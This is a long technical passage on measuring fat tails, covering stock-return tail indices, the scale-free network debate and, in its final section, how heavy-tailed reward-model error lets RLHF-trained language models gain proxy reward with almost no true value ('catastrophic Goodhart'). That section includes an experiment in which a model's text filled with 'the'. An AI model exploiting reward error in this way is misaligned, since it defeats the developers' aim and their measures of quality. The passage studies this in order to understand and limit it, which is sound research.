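For example, if 1% of price changes exceed 4 and 0.1% exceed 8.6, the share falls by a factor of 10 as the threshold grows by a factor of 2.15, so ν is ln 10 / ln 2.15, or 3.0.

The result depends on the range chosen in step 3. Its standard error is also misleading, because the usual regression formula treats the points on the graph as independent. Each point counts all the observations beyond it, so neighbouring points share most of their data.

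### Values near 3

By the 1990s, economists and physicists had far more data. *Scaling of the distribution of fluctuations of financial market indices* (Gopikrishnan, Plerou and colleagues, 1999) used about 1.2 million one-minute returns of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, from 1984 to 1996. For returns between 3 and 50 standard deviations, log-log regression gave a ν of 3.05 ± 0.04 for rises and 2.94 ± 0.08 for falls. A version of the Hill estimator gave 2.93 ± 0.11 and 3.02 ± 0.15. The stated errors were larger for Hill, although both methods used the same range. Daily returns of the main Tokyo and Hong Kong indices also gave about 3.

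Closer to the centre, between 0.5 and 3 standard deviations, the slopes were only 1.6 and 1.7. So the same data set could give an estimate of ν near Mandelbrot's or near 3, depending on the range fitted.

LeBaron (2008), in *Robust Properties of Stock Return Tails*, studied 14 American companies over 21,016 trading days from 1926 to 2004. To correct the Hill estimator's bias, he fitted a straight line to the estimates of 1/ν for many values of k and extended it to k = 0. The resulting ν values were generally near 3 and well above 2, with standard errors of about 0.1. However, he tested the method only on samples from Student's t, and the line is fitted to Hill estimates that use as much as a quarter of all returns.

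### What the estimators give for simulated stable data

Many economists took tail-index estimates above 2 as proof that returns do not follow a stable law. McCulloch (1997), in *Measuring Tail Thickness to Estimate the Stable Index Alpha*, showed that this inference is invalid, because stable laws with ν as low as 1.65 can be expected to produce such estimates. Meerschaert and Scheffler (1998), in *A simple robust estimation method for the thickness of heavy tails*, report his simulation, which applied the Hill estimator to the top 50 observations in each of 100 samples of 3,000. When the true ν was 1.8, the median estimate was 2.45, and half of the estimates lay between 2.21 and 2.85. When the true ν was 1.9, the median was 3.59.

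Weron (2001), in *Levy-stable distributions revisited*, examined how much data would solve the problem. He simulated symmetric stable samples of 10,000, one million and 100 million draws, and applied both log-log regression and the Hill estimator.

| True ν | Draws | Log-log regression | Hill estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10,000 | not given | 1.0 to 1.1 |
| 1.5 | 10,000 | not given | 1.5 to 1.6 |
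| 1.8 | 10,000 | 2.89 | 2.8 to 2.9 |
| 1.8 | 1 million | 1.83 | right only within the top 400 |
| 1.8 | 100 million | 1.82 | right only for k from 25,000 to 60,000 |
| 1.95 | 10,000 | 4.99 or 4.19 | 4.4 to 4.6 |
| 1.95 | 1 million | 2.07 | above 2 for every k |
| 1.95 | 100 million | 2.02 | below 2 only within the top 20,000 |

(For ν = 1.95 and 10,000 draws, Weron's text gives a slope of 4.99 and his table gives 4.19.) His estimates from the two larger samples came so close to the true value because he fitted the regression line only to the top 0.5% of draws or fewer. The Hill estimator needed an even smaller share. With 100 million draws and a true ν of 1.8, it was right only when it used the top 0.06% or less.

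Weron's results seem to come from one sample per setting, and he excluded the most extreme values from his regressions as outliers. In the small samples, those values are almost the only draws from the true tail. But McCulloch's 100 repetitions show the same bias in the Hill estimates, so neither an unlucky draw nor the treatment of outliers can explain it.

### The temporary slope

The cause is the shape of a stable law when ν is a little below 2. The middle of the distribution looks almost normal, and the power law holds only for a small share of the draws. For the standard symmetric law with ν = 1.8, the tail function approaches 0.092 · x^(−1.8), while for ν = 1.95 it approaches 0.024 · x^(−1.95). On a log-log graph, the curve has to fall more steeply than this low power-law line to reach it from the middle, and the steep part can look straight over some range.

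For ν = 1.8, the local slope rises to about 3.1 near the level that one draw in 50 exceeds. It then falls to 2.5 at about one in 150 and 1.9 at one in 1,000. The next table shows how this affects the Hill estimate in a sample of 10,000.

| Largest draws used | Typical estimate of ν | Approximate standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 50 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| 300 | 2.7 | 0.16 |
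| 500 | 2.8 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 2.6 | 0.08 |
| True value | 1.8 | |

The estimate stays between 2.6 and 2.8 as the number of top draws used rises from about 300 to 900. An analyst who looks for a flat stretch of the Hill plot will find one here, but it gives a wrong estimate with a small standard error. In Weron's sample, the flat stretch ran from k = 200 to 400 at about 2.85, and a published rule for choosing the best k also pointed to it. Estimates based on the top 10 or 50 draws are nearly right on average, but too noisy to give anyone a reason to prefer them.

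Mandelbrot had predicted this bias in 1963. He noted that on a log-log graph the Cauchy curve stays below its final straight line, whereas the curve of a stable law close to the normal first rises above its line and then drops steeply towards it. He calculated that the shape changes at a ν of about 1.5, above which small samples overestimate ν. Fama also warned that log-log graphs are a weak way to estimate ν when it is close to 2. The bias affects Mandelbrot's own estimate less, because he compared the data with the whole theoretical curve, including the steep part.

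Using too many observations makes the Hill estimate too low for Student's t with ν = 4 but too high here, so an analyst who doesn't know the distribution can't tell which correction to apply. The two families can even look alike over the range that a typical sample covers, as their quantiles show.

| Share of draws above the level | Stable, ν = 1.8 | Student's t, ν = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
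| 1 in 100 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| 1 in 200 | 5.6 | 5.8 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 12.6 | 10.2 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 44 | 22 |
| 1 in 1 million | 570 | 103 |

The levels agree to within 7% as far as one draw in 200, even though only one distribution has infinite variance. In a sample of 10,000, only the ten or so largest values clearly distinguish the two distributions.

Suppose the payoffs in a strategy space followed this stable law. Someone who sampled 10,000 strategies and used the top 500 would estimate ν at 2.8 and expect the best of a million strategies to score about 120, but the typical best score would be about 570. As with the fire losses, the error affects Υ much less. With γ = 0.2, the estimated limit would be 1.67 and the true one 1.39.

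One way to detect the problem is to simulate samples of the same size as the data from several candidate distributions and apply the estimator to each at the same k. If two candidates with very different values of ν both reproduce the observed estimate, the sample is too small to choose between them. *Monte Carlo-based tail exponent estimator* (2012) uses simulations of stable laws as the basis of a method for market data.

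### The case against infinite variance

Fitting a stable law to all the returns avoids the use of tail estimators, which are unreliable for stable data. McCulloch did this for stock returns and obtained an index of 1.845. But *Estimating the Stable Index α in Order to Measure Tail Thickness* (DuMouchel, 1983) had already shown that the fitted index is not a robust measure of how fast the tail falls when the true distribution isn't stable. Most of the data are in the middle of the distribution, so the middle largely determines the fit.

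For example, one of McCulloch's own methods uses the ratio of the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles to the distance between the 25th and 75th. For Student's t with ν = 3, whose tail index is 3, this ratio is 3.08, which corresponds to a stable index of about 1.5. The method would therefore imply infinite variance for data whose variance is finite. Weron accepted that such methods may mislead more than the Hill estimator if the data aren't stable, and that his paper doesn't demonstrate that returns are stable.

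Meerschaert and Scheffler's alternative estimator has a similar limitation. It relies on the sum of n squared deviations growing like n^(2/ν) when ν is below 2. On simulated stable data with ν = 1.8 it did very well, with a median estimate of 1.84. But for any data with finite variance it tends to 2, even if the true tail index is 3. The estimate also depends on the unit of measurement. Multiplying 3,000 observations by 10 would change an estimate of 1.84 to 1.23.

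Weron's argument is also weaker for the S&P 500 data than for small samples. In a million draws from a stable law with ν = 1.8, a few huge values inflate the standard deviation to at least 2.5 on the scale of the table above. Three standard deviations is then about 7.5, where the local slope has fallen to 2.0. Under this law, a line fitted from 3 to 50 standard deviations should have a slope below 2, but Gopikrishnan and colleagues found 3. A ν closer to 2 would give a steeper start followed by a clear bend. Weron did find a slope below 2 among the most extreme falls, beyond 20 standard deviations. But there are few such falls, and many may come from the same few days because the period includes the crash of October 1987.

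Gopikrishnan and colleagues also have evidence that doesn't depend on measuring a slope. They shuffled the one-minute returns, which removes any dependence between successive returns but leaves their distribution unchanged, and then added them up in groups. The sums soon approached a normal distribution, whereas sums of independent stable draws would have kept their shape. When the returns were added up in their original order, the distribution kept its shape for up to about four days, then slowly approached the normal. This is probably because large price changes tend to follow one another, so successive returns aren't independent.

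Grabchak and Samorodnitsky (2010), in *Do Financial Returns Have Finite or Infinite Variance?*, point out that estimates of ν rise from daily to weekly to monthly returns, which can't happen if returns are independent and stable. It shouldn't happen if returns follow an exact power law with ν = 3 either, because a huge sum of such returns almost always contains one huge return, so the sum has the same ν. They suggest that returns follow a power law only up to some level. As an example, they cut off a Pareto distribution with ν = 1.5 at 140 times its starting value. Sums of 50 draws looked like a stable distribution with infinite variance, while sums of 1,000 looked like a normal distribution.

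### Current views on asset returns

Most researchers now accept fat tails but reject stable laws. Bouchaud (2026), in *Mandelbrot, Financial Markets and the Origins of "Econophysics"*, writes that the stable hypothesis fails in detail, because very large returns are rarer than it predicts. Mandelbrot's broader claim has held up: extreme returns are far more common than under a normal distribution. *Estimating the tail index of Pareto-type distributions from geometric records* (2026) finds daily returns of the Dow Jones index from 1985 to 2025 consistent with ν = 3. *Retained hidden excess generates memory in price-limited markets* (2026) fits Student's t distributions to several stock indices and also finds values of ν centred near 3.

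The second digit is much less certain. The survey *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) cites a published range of 2 to 5 and notes that dependence between returns makes the estimates less precise than they appear. Researchers also disagree about whether ν is constant over time. *On the Rank Condition of Tail Index Regressions and a Comparative Study* (2025) examined 24,114 daily returns of the S&P 500 from 1929 to 2024 and found mixed evidence.

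## Testing for a power law: the dispute over scale-free networks

The Hill estimator gives a tail index for any sample, whether or not the tail is fat. Beale and colleagues therefore want to know first whether the returns are fat-tailed, but their only advice is to "observe" whether they are. Network scientists have argued openly about how to decide this.

A network consists of nodes, such as people or computers, and the links between them. A node's degree is its number of links. From the late 1990s, researchers reported that degrees follow a power law in networks as different as the World Wide Web and interacting proteins. They called such networks "scale-free", because a power law has the same form at every scale. Much of the evidence was data that looked like a straight line on a log-log plot. A paper posted in January 2018 disputed the claim and revived the debate, according to Quanta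 Magazine's *Scant Evidence of Power Laws Found in Real-World Networks* (2018). Both sides used methods that would work equally well on the payoffs of strategies.

### The four-step procedure

The 2018 paper relied on a procedure from Clauset, Shalizi and Newman's *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007). They define α by the density, which is proportional to x^(−α), while ν is the exponent for the tail function. Integrating the density raises the power by one, so α = ν + 1, and their α of 2.5 corresponds to a ν of 1.5.

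1. Take a value from the data as the cut-off x_min, discard everything below it, and fit a power law to the rest by maximum likelihood.
2. Measure the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the remaining data and that of the fitted power law. Repeat for other cut-offs and keep the one with the smallest distance.
3. Simulate many data sets from the fitted power law, repeat the first two steps on each, and count how often the simulated distance is larger than the real one. That share is the p-value. If it is 0.1 or less, reject the power law.
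4. Fit rival distributions, such as the lognormal, to the same data above the cut-off and compare likelihoods.

For continuous data, the formula in the first step is the Hill estimator, and adding 1 to its estimate of ν gives α. Degrees are whole numbers and need a different formula, especially when the cut-off is low. In a simulation of 10,000 whole numbers with a cut-off of 1 and a true α of 2.5, the continuous formula gave an estimate of 4.46 and the discrete formula gave 2.49.

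The second step automates the usual trade-off between bias and noise in choosing a threshold. Clauset and colleagues found that it works well with about 1,000 or more observations above the threshold.

The simulated data sets in the third step have as many observations as the real one. Each observation comes from the fitted power law with probability equal to the share of real data above the cut-off. Otherwise it is picked at random from the real data below the cut-off. Refitting every simulated set is essential because a fitted curve is closer to its data than the true curve is. For a p-value accurate to about 0.01, Clauset and colleagues recommend 2,500 simulations.

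A low p-value is evidence against a power law, but a high one is weak evidence for it. In their tests with 100 observations, samples from a lognormal and an exponential typically passed too. The fourth step is meant to deal with this. It adds up the differences in log likelihood,

R = Σ [ln p₁(xᵢ) − ln p₂(xᵢ)]

where p₁ is the fitted power law and p₂ the rival. A positive R favours the power law. To judge whether its sign could be due to chance, one divides R by σ√n, where n is the number of observations at or above the cut-off and σ is the standard deviation of the individual differences, and compares the result with a standard normal distribution.

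Clauset and colleagues applied these steps to 24 data sets that others had described as power laws, and 17 passed the third step. One of the 17 was the degrees of 22,688 "autonomous systems", the separately run networks that make up the internet. The best cut-off was 21 links, which left 770 nodes, with a ν of 1.12 and a p-value of 0.29. But the comparison with the lognormal was inconclusive. Among the 24 data sets, this comparison ruled out the lognormal only for web download sizes, which had already failed the power-law test. Even for word counts in *Moby Dick*, the only data set they rated as "good" support for a power law, the comparison with the lognormal had a p-value of 0.69.

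### Nearly a thousand networks

In *Scale-free networks are rare*, Broido and Clauset (2019) ran the procedure on 928 network data sets from biology, technology, transport and social life. Many networks have several sets of degrees, such as counts of links in and links out, so they split the data into 3,662 simple graphs. They then sorted the networks into overlapping categories.

| Category | Requirement | Share of networks |
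|---|---|---|
| Not scale free | Neither Super-Weak nor Weakest | 49% |
| Super-Weak | No rival beats the power law in at least half of the graphs | 46% |
| Weakest | Power law not rejected in at least half of the graphs | 29% |
| Weak | Weakest, with at least 50 nodes above the cut-off | 19% |
| Strong | Weak and Super-Weak, with ν between 1 and 2 in at least half of the graphs | 10% |
| Strongest | Strong for at least 90% of the graphs, Super-Weak for at least 95% | 4% |

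No social network reached the Strong category, but 28% of technological networks did. The lognormal fitted significantly better than the power law in 48% of cases and significantly worse in 12%. Even the exponential fitted better than the power law in 41% of cases and worse in 33%.

The last two rows are too strict for testing a strategy space. Their range for ν matters to network theorists because it gives a finite mean and an infinite variance, but payoffs with ν = 4 would fail even though they are also fat-tailed. The Weakest category is closer to what Beale and colleagues need. Its 29% share depends heavily on which networks are in the collection, because 28% of them are growth patterns of fungi and slime moulds, all classed as Not Scale Free. Without these, the Weakest share rises to 40%.

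### The reply

Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018), in *Scale-Free Networks Well Done*, objected that the procedure tests for an exact power law above some cut-off, which real processes rarely produce. They used the full definition of a fat tail, which allows a slowly varying factor L.

The standard model of a scale-free network has a fat tail by definition, but its degrees do not follow an exact power law. In this model, preferential attachment, each new node links to existing nodes with probability proportional to their degree. In the simplest version, the share of nodes with degree above k tends to 2/((k + 1)(k + 2)). This approaches 2/k² as k grows, so the tail index ν is 2. But the local slope is 1.74 at k = 10 and 1.97 at k = 100, and it never reaches 2. With enough data, a test would therefore reject an exact power law above any fixed cut-off.

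Voitalov and colleagues also argue that the looser definition cannot be tested, because L can take any shape over the range that a finite sample covers. For example, a Pareto tail that supplies only one draw in 5,000 cannot be detected in much smaller samples. A finite network can also appear to have a power-law tail when the limiting distribution has none. This happens in a variant of preferential attachment where well-connected nodes attract links slightly more strongly, and the network may need about 10^17 nodes before the absence of a power law becomes noticeable.

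They compare three estimates of ξ instead of running a test: Hill, the moment estimator and a kernel estimator, which gives smoothly varying weights to the largest observations. To choose how many observations to use, they resample the data at two smaller sizes, find where two estimators agree best, and extrapolate to the full sample. They call the degrees "not power-law" if any estimate is zero or negative, "power-law" if all three exceed 1/4 (ν below 4), and "hardly power-law" otherwise. They admit that the 1/4 threshold is arbitrary.

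They applied this rule to 115 networks with at least 1,000 nodes. Of the 35 undirected networks, 49% were power-law, and 29% had all three estimates of ν below 2. Of the 49 directed networks, 24% were power-law for both incoming and outgoing links, and 82% were for at least one.

In a second reply, *Problems with classification, hypothesis testing, and estimator convergence* (2020), van der Hoorn, Voitalov and colleagues simulated preferential attachment with a ν of 1.1, growing 100 networks of each size. Below about 10,000 nodes, the estimates were so inaccurate that the procedure usually rejected the power law. About 70% of Broido and Clauset's networks are smaller than that. The simulations don't show how many real networks the procedure misjudged, since small samples also make it harder to reject an incorrect power law.

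### Definition, estimator or data

Most of the gap between 4% and 49% comes from definitions. The 4% counts only networks in which nearly all the graphs have a ν between 1 and 2 and no alternative distribution fits better, whereas the 49% counts any network with three estimates of ν below 4. If we use Broido and Clauset's Weakest category and exclude the fungi, the gap shrinks to 40% against 49%. The 49% is 17 of 35 networks, so its 95% interval runs from about 32% to 65%. The two criteria still measure different things, so they may not select the same networks even though the totals are similar.

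The two sides largely agree on well-known examples. Voitalov and colleagues find a power law with infinite variance in the internet's network of autonomous systems, and Broido and Clauset put about half of their versions of that network in the Strong category. Neither side finds a power law in California's road network or in most others.

The choice of estimator has a smaller but still meaningful effect. In *Automatic Threshold Selection Leaves Finite-Degree Bias in Network Power-Law Fits*, Wang (2026) refitted 3,440 sets of degrees from Broido and Clauset's collection. Many nodes often share the degree at the threshold, and a continuous fit can include some of them and leave out others. In 9.9% of cases, this choice alone moved ν across 2, the boundary between finite and infinite variance. Switching from a continuous to a discrete fit did the same in 10.6% of cases. For one network of 9,875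 co-authors, the usual threshold search kept 58 nodes and gave a ν of 6.05, while restricting the search to a range of larger tails kept 579 nodes and gave 3.02. Wang also proves that, in two standard network models, the bias shrinks no faster than the sampling error, so it isn't safe to ignore even in a large network.

Testing for a power law is also harder because many networks are only partly known. If some of a node's links are missing, its recorded degree is wrong. *Distinguishing subsampled power laws from other heavy-tailed distributions* (2024) addresses this problem. A random sample of strategies avoids it, since leaving out one strategy doesn't change the payoff of another.

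### Why the lognormal is so hard to rule out

Above a cut-off, the density of a lognormal is proportional to

x^(−1 + m/s²) · e^(−(ln x)²/(2s²))

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of ln x. Suppose s grows without limit and m falls so that m/s² stays equal to −ν. The second factor then tends to 1, which leaves x^(−ν−1), a Pareto density. Every Pareto tail is therefore a limit of lognormal tails, and the best-fitting lognormal can't have a lower likelihood than the best-fitting power law.

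This weakens part of Broido and Clauset's case. They report that the lognormal fits as well as or better than the power law in 88% of networks, but with unrestricted fitting the figure should be 100%. The power law can fit better only if the software limits m and s or stops before reaching the lognormal's best fit. The usual p-value for R also fails when the true distribution is a power law, because the two fitted curves become nearly identical and both R and σ approach zero.

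Baquero and Menezes (2026), in *Bitcoin UTXO Values Are Heavy-Tailed but not Power-Law Distributed*, show how to make the comparison properly. They studied unspent outputs, the separate amounts of bitcoin recorded in the currency's ledger, at eight dates from 2012 to 2025. Because the lognormal has a built-in advantage, they measured how much better it fits even when the data really come from a power law. Its margin in the real data was larger than this at six of the eight dates. They also compared how well each distribution predicted data left out of the fit, and the power law did worse at nearly every date.

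They rejected the power law at all eight dates using the simulated p-value. The local value of ν rises from about 0.5 above 0.1 bitcoin to about 1.2 above 100 bitcoin. At seven of the dates, the fitted power law predicts several outputs that are each larger than all the bitcoin in existence. But they could clearly separate a lognormal from a power law with an exponential cut-off at only two dates, even with up to 170 million outputs in the ledger and samples of about half a million to 1.3 million.

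Suppose payoffs are lognormal and we want a 90% chance of detecting, at the 5% level, the curvature that distinguishes them from a Pareto. If we use the top 10% of the sample, we need roughly 400 exceedances, or 4,000 strategies. Using the top 1% takes about 1,100 exceedances, or 110,000 strategies, and using the top 0.1% takes about two million strategies. These estimates are the same for every s.

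The rule for choosing the cut-off makes this worse, because it raises the cut-off until the remaining data look straight. In a small sample, it may discard the evidence against a power law. *The power law in human mobility is a mixture artifact* (2026) shows this effect in data on travel distances. With a few thousand trips, the top 14 to 16% looked like a Pareto tail, but with 10,000 trips no such tail remained.

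At the 20% tail, the mobility study also rejected a Pareto distribution for 53% of individual travellers but for only 17% of pooled samples of the same size. Pooling different people made the tail look more like a power law. A strategy space that mixes several families of strategies could look fat-tailed in the same way, which is a reason to test each family separately.

Voitalov and colleagues' rule can classify a distribution as a power law when it isn't one, which is the opposite weakness to that of a test for an exact power law. The true ξ of a lognormal distribution is zero, but for a large lognormal sample with s = 2, the top 1% gives a Hill estimate of about 0.68 and a moment estimate of about 0.58. Both are far above the rule's threshold of 1/4, so the rule would probably classify this sample as a power law.

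### What the choice changes for a search

In the model of Beale and colleagues, switching between lognormal and Pareto payoffs reverses the conclusion in the limit when γ is positive, but the difference can be small for a search of realistic size. The next table compares lognormal payoffs that have a median of 1 and s = 2 with the Pareto tail (ν = 1.5) that the Hill estimator would fit to their top 1%. As before, 10% of strategies are red, γ is 0.2 and Δ is 0.

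| | Lognormal | Fitted Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| Typical best of a million | 13,000 | 54,000 |
| Typical best of a billion | 160,000 | 5.8 million |
| Red winner, search of a million | 15% | 13% |
| Red winner, search of a billion | 16% | 13% |
| Red winner in the limit | 100% | 13% |

Fitting a Pareto to lognormal payoffs would overestimate the best payoff in a billion by a factor of 36, but it would hardly change the estimated risk of a red winner. The lognormal's slope changes slowly, which makes it hard to distinguish from a Pareto and also makes the red advantage grow slowly.

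A power law with an exponential cut-off is the more dangerous rival. Broido and Clauset found that it fitted significantly better than the pure power law in 56% of networks. If the tail function is x^(−ν) e^(−x/c), the odds that a strategy above the level w is red exceed those of a random pick by a factor of

(1 + γ)^ν · e^(γw/((1 + γ)c))

With ν = 2 and c = 100, a sample of 10,000 strategies typically reaches a payoff of about 70. The pure power law predicts two strategies with payoffs at least that high and the cut-off form predicts one, so nobody could tell the two forms apart from the largest payoffs. For the same η and γ as in the table, the pure power law gives a red winner 14% of the time at every size of search. The cut-off form gives one about 20% of the time in a search of a million strategies and 36% in a search of a billion.

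A regulator therefore learns more by calculating the probability of a red winner under every distribution that the sample can't rule out, at the size of the planned search, than by classifying the payoffs as fat-tailed or not. If the probabilities are close, the choice of distribution doesn't matter for that decision. If they are as far apart as 14% and 36%, the regulator should plan for the higher one until a larger sample rules out the distribution that gives it.

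## Reward models: when fat-tailed error defeats optimisation

A fat tail keeps the risk of a bad winner finite in the insurance model, but a heavy tail can have the opposite effect in language model training.

Developers commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They start with a base model that already writes fluent text. People compare pairs of its answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to predict how highly people would rate any answer. The developers then adjust the chatbot to raise the average predicted rating. The reward model makes mistakes, so its score is only a proxy reward, U. Kwa and colleagues write it as

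U = V + X

where V is the true value of the text and X is the error.

To keep the chatbot close to text that the reward model can judge, developers subtract a penalty. Training then maximises

average of U − β · KL(P‖Q)

Here Q is the distribution of texts from the base model, P is the distribution from the trained model (the "policy"), and β sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of ln(P(y)/Q(y)) over texts y drawn from P, measured in nats. It is zero if training has changed nothing. A policy that writes only the best one in a thousand of the base model's answers has a KL divergence of ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats.

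### Unlimited reward at almost no cost

The first theorem of Kwa and colleagues applies when rewards are heavy-tailed under the base model. For any target reward and any KL budget above zero, some policy has an average reward above the target and a KL divergence from the base model below the budget.

The proof constructs one. Pick a high threshold t and raise the probability of a reward above t to c/t, without changing the relative probabilities of the texts on either side of t. The average reward then rises by roughly c or more, because a share c/t of all texts now score above t. The cost is about

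(c/t) · ln[(c/t) / Pr(U > t)]

For a heavy tail, ln(1/Pr(U > t)) grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence shrinks to zero as t rises. The table shows the results of this method for Pareto rewards with ν = 3 and c = 10. The average reward rises by about 15 in every row.

| Threshold t | Chance of a reward above t, base model | Chance after the change | KL cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 1.06 |
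| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10^12 | 0.1% | 0.02 |
| 1 million | 1 in 10^18 | 0.001% | 0.0003 |

For exponential rewards with mean 1, the same method requires a KL divergence of about 10 nats for a gain of 10, however high the threshold t. For normal rewards, the required divergence grows with t. For lognormal rewards, it tends to zero as t grows, as it does for power laws, so the lognormal is grouped with them here.

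By the second theorem, if the true value V is light-tailed, a small KL allows only a small gain in V. Multiplying the probability of each text by e^(λV) and rescaling gives the largest increase in average V for a given KL. For a normal V, this increase is at most √(2d) standard deviations for a KL of d nats. In the last row of the table, that limit is 0.024 standard deviations, so the policy has gained 15 points of reward and almost no true value. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target.

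A third theorem extends the result to language models, which write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses the facts that, in RLHF, each new token is appended to the text so far and the reward depends only on the finished text. The recipe multiplies the probability of each finished text by a factor that depends only on its reward, and any such distribution over texts can be turned into token-by-token probabilities.

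Increasing β doesn't remove the problem, because with heavy-tailed rewards the training objective has no maximum for any positive β. But the theorems prove only that these policies exist, and training may not find them. In the last row of the table, the base model writes a text above the threshold once in 10^18 attempts, so a method that learns from samples would in practice never sample one. To reach such texts, it would need to learn from intermediate texts with gradually increasing rewards.

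Kwa and colleagues trained a small language model, Pythia 1B, on a proxy reward with two parts. One was the score from an existing reward model, which they treated as the true value, and the other was an artificial heavy-tailed bonus based on how often the word "the" appeared. The software adjusted the KL penalty's weight, β, to hold the KL divergence near 0.5, but the proxy reward still passed a billion and the text filled up with "the". Clipping the rewards would have prevented this. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) points out that the penalty also has errors, because developers estimate it from samples and clip it.

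### When a weaker penalty helps

The fourth theorem covers the favourable case, in which V and X are independent and light-tailed and V has no upper limit. The average true value of the optimal policy then grows without limit as β goes to zero. The printed proof is circular, since its last step assumes that the average of V goes to infinity, but a short calculation supports the result. The optimal policy multiplies the base probability of each text by e^(U/β) and rescales. Since e^(U/β) = e^(V/β) · e^(X/β) and V and X are independent, the policy reweights V exactly as if there were no error. For a normal V, the average rises by its variance divided by β, so halving β doubles the gain. The calculation requires e^(U/β) to have a finite average for every β, which is true of normal rewards but not exponential ones.

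Two more theorems replace the KL penalty with a cut-off that keeps only texts with U above t, where t is allowed to rise. If the error is subexponential and V has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average V of the kept texts approaches the average over all texts as t rises. Suppose the error is Pareto with ν = 3 and t is 1,000. A text with V = 5 needs an error above 995 to pass, while a text with V = 0 needs one above 1,000. The first is only 1.5% more likely, so the cut-off barely favours texts with higher V. With a standard normal error and t = 10, the text with V = 5 is about 4 × 10^16 times as likely to pass as the text with V = 0. For errors with tails this thin, the average V of the kept texts grows without limit if V has no upper limit.

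When both tails are power laws, "sufficiently lighter" means that the tail index of V exceeds that of X by more than 1. If the difference is between 0 and 1, error still explains nearly all the very high scores, but the few that come from V are so valuable that the average V grows without limit as the score threshold rises.

The first three theorems don't assume that V and X are independent. The last three do, and Kwa and colleagues say that real reward models seem to violate the assumption. They give a counterexample in which V is standard normal and the error is normal with variance 4 if V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. All the tails are thin and the error averages zero at every V, yet the average V no longer grows without limit. (They give its limit as 0. It should be 1, because a normal error still favours the highest V within the noisy range.)

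*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general version for bounded true values. If the error is normally distributed but its spread depends on the true value, selecting for very high scores leads to the true value where the error has the largest spread. If the worst answers have the noisiest scores, a strong enough search ends up with the worst answers. In one simulation where this happened, the proxy still ranked two random options correctly 83% of the time. Thin-tailed error is therefore safe only with some assumption about how it depends on the true value.

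### Weak, strong and benign Goodhart

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also model the measure as the goal plus a discrepancy, but without a KL penalty. They keep the fraction α of options that score highest on the measure and calculate the correlation between the measure and the goal within that group. The Goodhart effect is "weak" if this correlation falls to about zero, making further selection useless, and "strong" if it becomes negative, making further selection harmful.

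When the goal is uniform between 0 and 1, an exponential discrepancy produces the weak form. If the discrepancy has mean 0.1, the average goal rises to 0.90 and stays there as the search becomes more selective. If the discrepancy follows a power law, the average goal rises at first, then falls back to 0.5, its value without selection. The correlation is negative during the fall because the mean excess of a power law is proportional to the threshold. Options with a low goal need a larger discrepancy to pass the cut-off, so they also overshoot it by more on average.

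One can safely select much further when the discrepancy between the measure and the goal is normal than when it follows a power law. If the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.99 over the whole space, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest keeping no less than the top 14% for a power-law discrepancy. Their rough limit for a normal discrepancy works out to the top two in 100 billion.

Two of their results need qualifying. In one theorem, they state that the correlation becomes negative if both quantities follow power laws and the discrepancy has the fatter tail. But the constant in their formula has the required sign only if the two tail indices differ by more than 1, the same condition as in the cut-off theorem above. They also found numerically that with a lognormal discrepancy the goal rises, falls and then rises again to a new high. The second rise can't last, because a lognormal is subexponential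 and the cut-off theorem therefore implies that the average goal eventually returns to its starting value.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption. They add a "benign" form, in which the correlation goes to zero but the goal still reaches its maximum, and reserve "strong" for cases where the goal falls to its minimum. If the goal and the discrepancy are jointly normal and the goal has the larger variance, the effect is always benign. This result requires only that the measure and the goal are positively correlated at the start, which the variance condition guarantees. Their conclusion that dependence doesn't change the outcome when both tails are light is true for jointly normal variables, but not for the normal errors with varying spread described above.

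Their heavy-tailed example has an exponential goal and a power-law discrepancy that tends to be large when the goal is small. As the cut-off m rises, the average goal falls to zero like m^(−ν), where ν is the tail index of the discrepancy. A lighter tail makes this fall faster, as they stress, but it also makes a given m harder to reach. The share of options above m also falls like m^(−ν), so a search that keeps the top one in 1,000 ends with an average goal of about 0.001 for any ν.

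In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) draw on this work to argue that developers need a limit on optimisation, because the strong form is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI and because nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. The second reason has good support, since Gui and colleagues prove that no finite sample of answers can rule out a decline in a larger search. The first doesn't follow from the theorems, which describe what happens under each distribution but not how common each distribution is.

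### The 2024 measurements

Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of two open reward models, OpenAssistant's model based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. Each scored 30,000 strings of 1,024 random tokens. Starling also scored 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens that the chatbot Llama 7B-chat had generated from five random starting tokens. The Llama texts are more relevant because the theorems concern the rewards of text from the base model.

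| Reward model | Texts | Quantile plots | Hill plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | Random tokens | Close to normal | Not shown |
| Starling 7B-alpha | Random tokens | Heavier than normal, with an outlier on the exponential plot | Near 0.20 over part of the range |
| Starling 7B-alpha | Written by Llama 7B-chat | Roughly normal, lighter than exponential | Never settles |

The rewards were judged consistent with light tails, though the result for Starling on random strings was ambiguous. A Hill estimate of 0.20 would mean ν = 5 if the tail were a power law, but it is weak evidence of a fat tail because the Hill estimator can give nearly as high a value for exponential data. The estimate also depends on where zero is, and a reward model trained on comparisons has no natural zero, because adding 10 to every reward leaves all the comparisons unchanged. The ξ estimate from a generalised Pareto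 fit doesn't depend on where zero is. With the top 300 of the 30,000 strings, its standard error would be about 0.07, small enough to distinguish 0.20 from zero.

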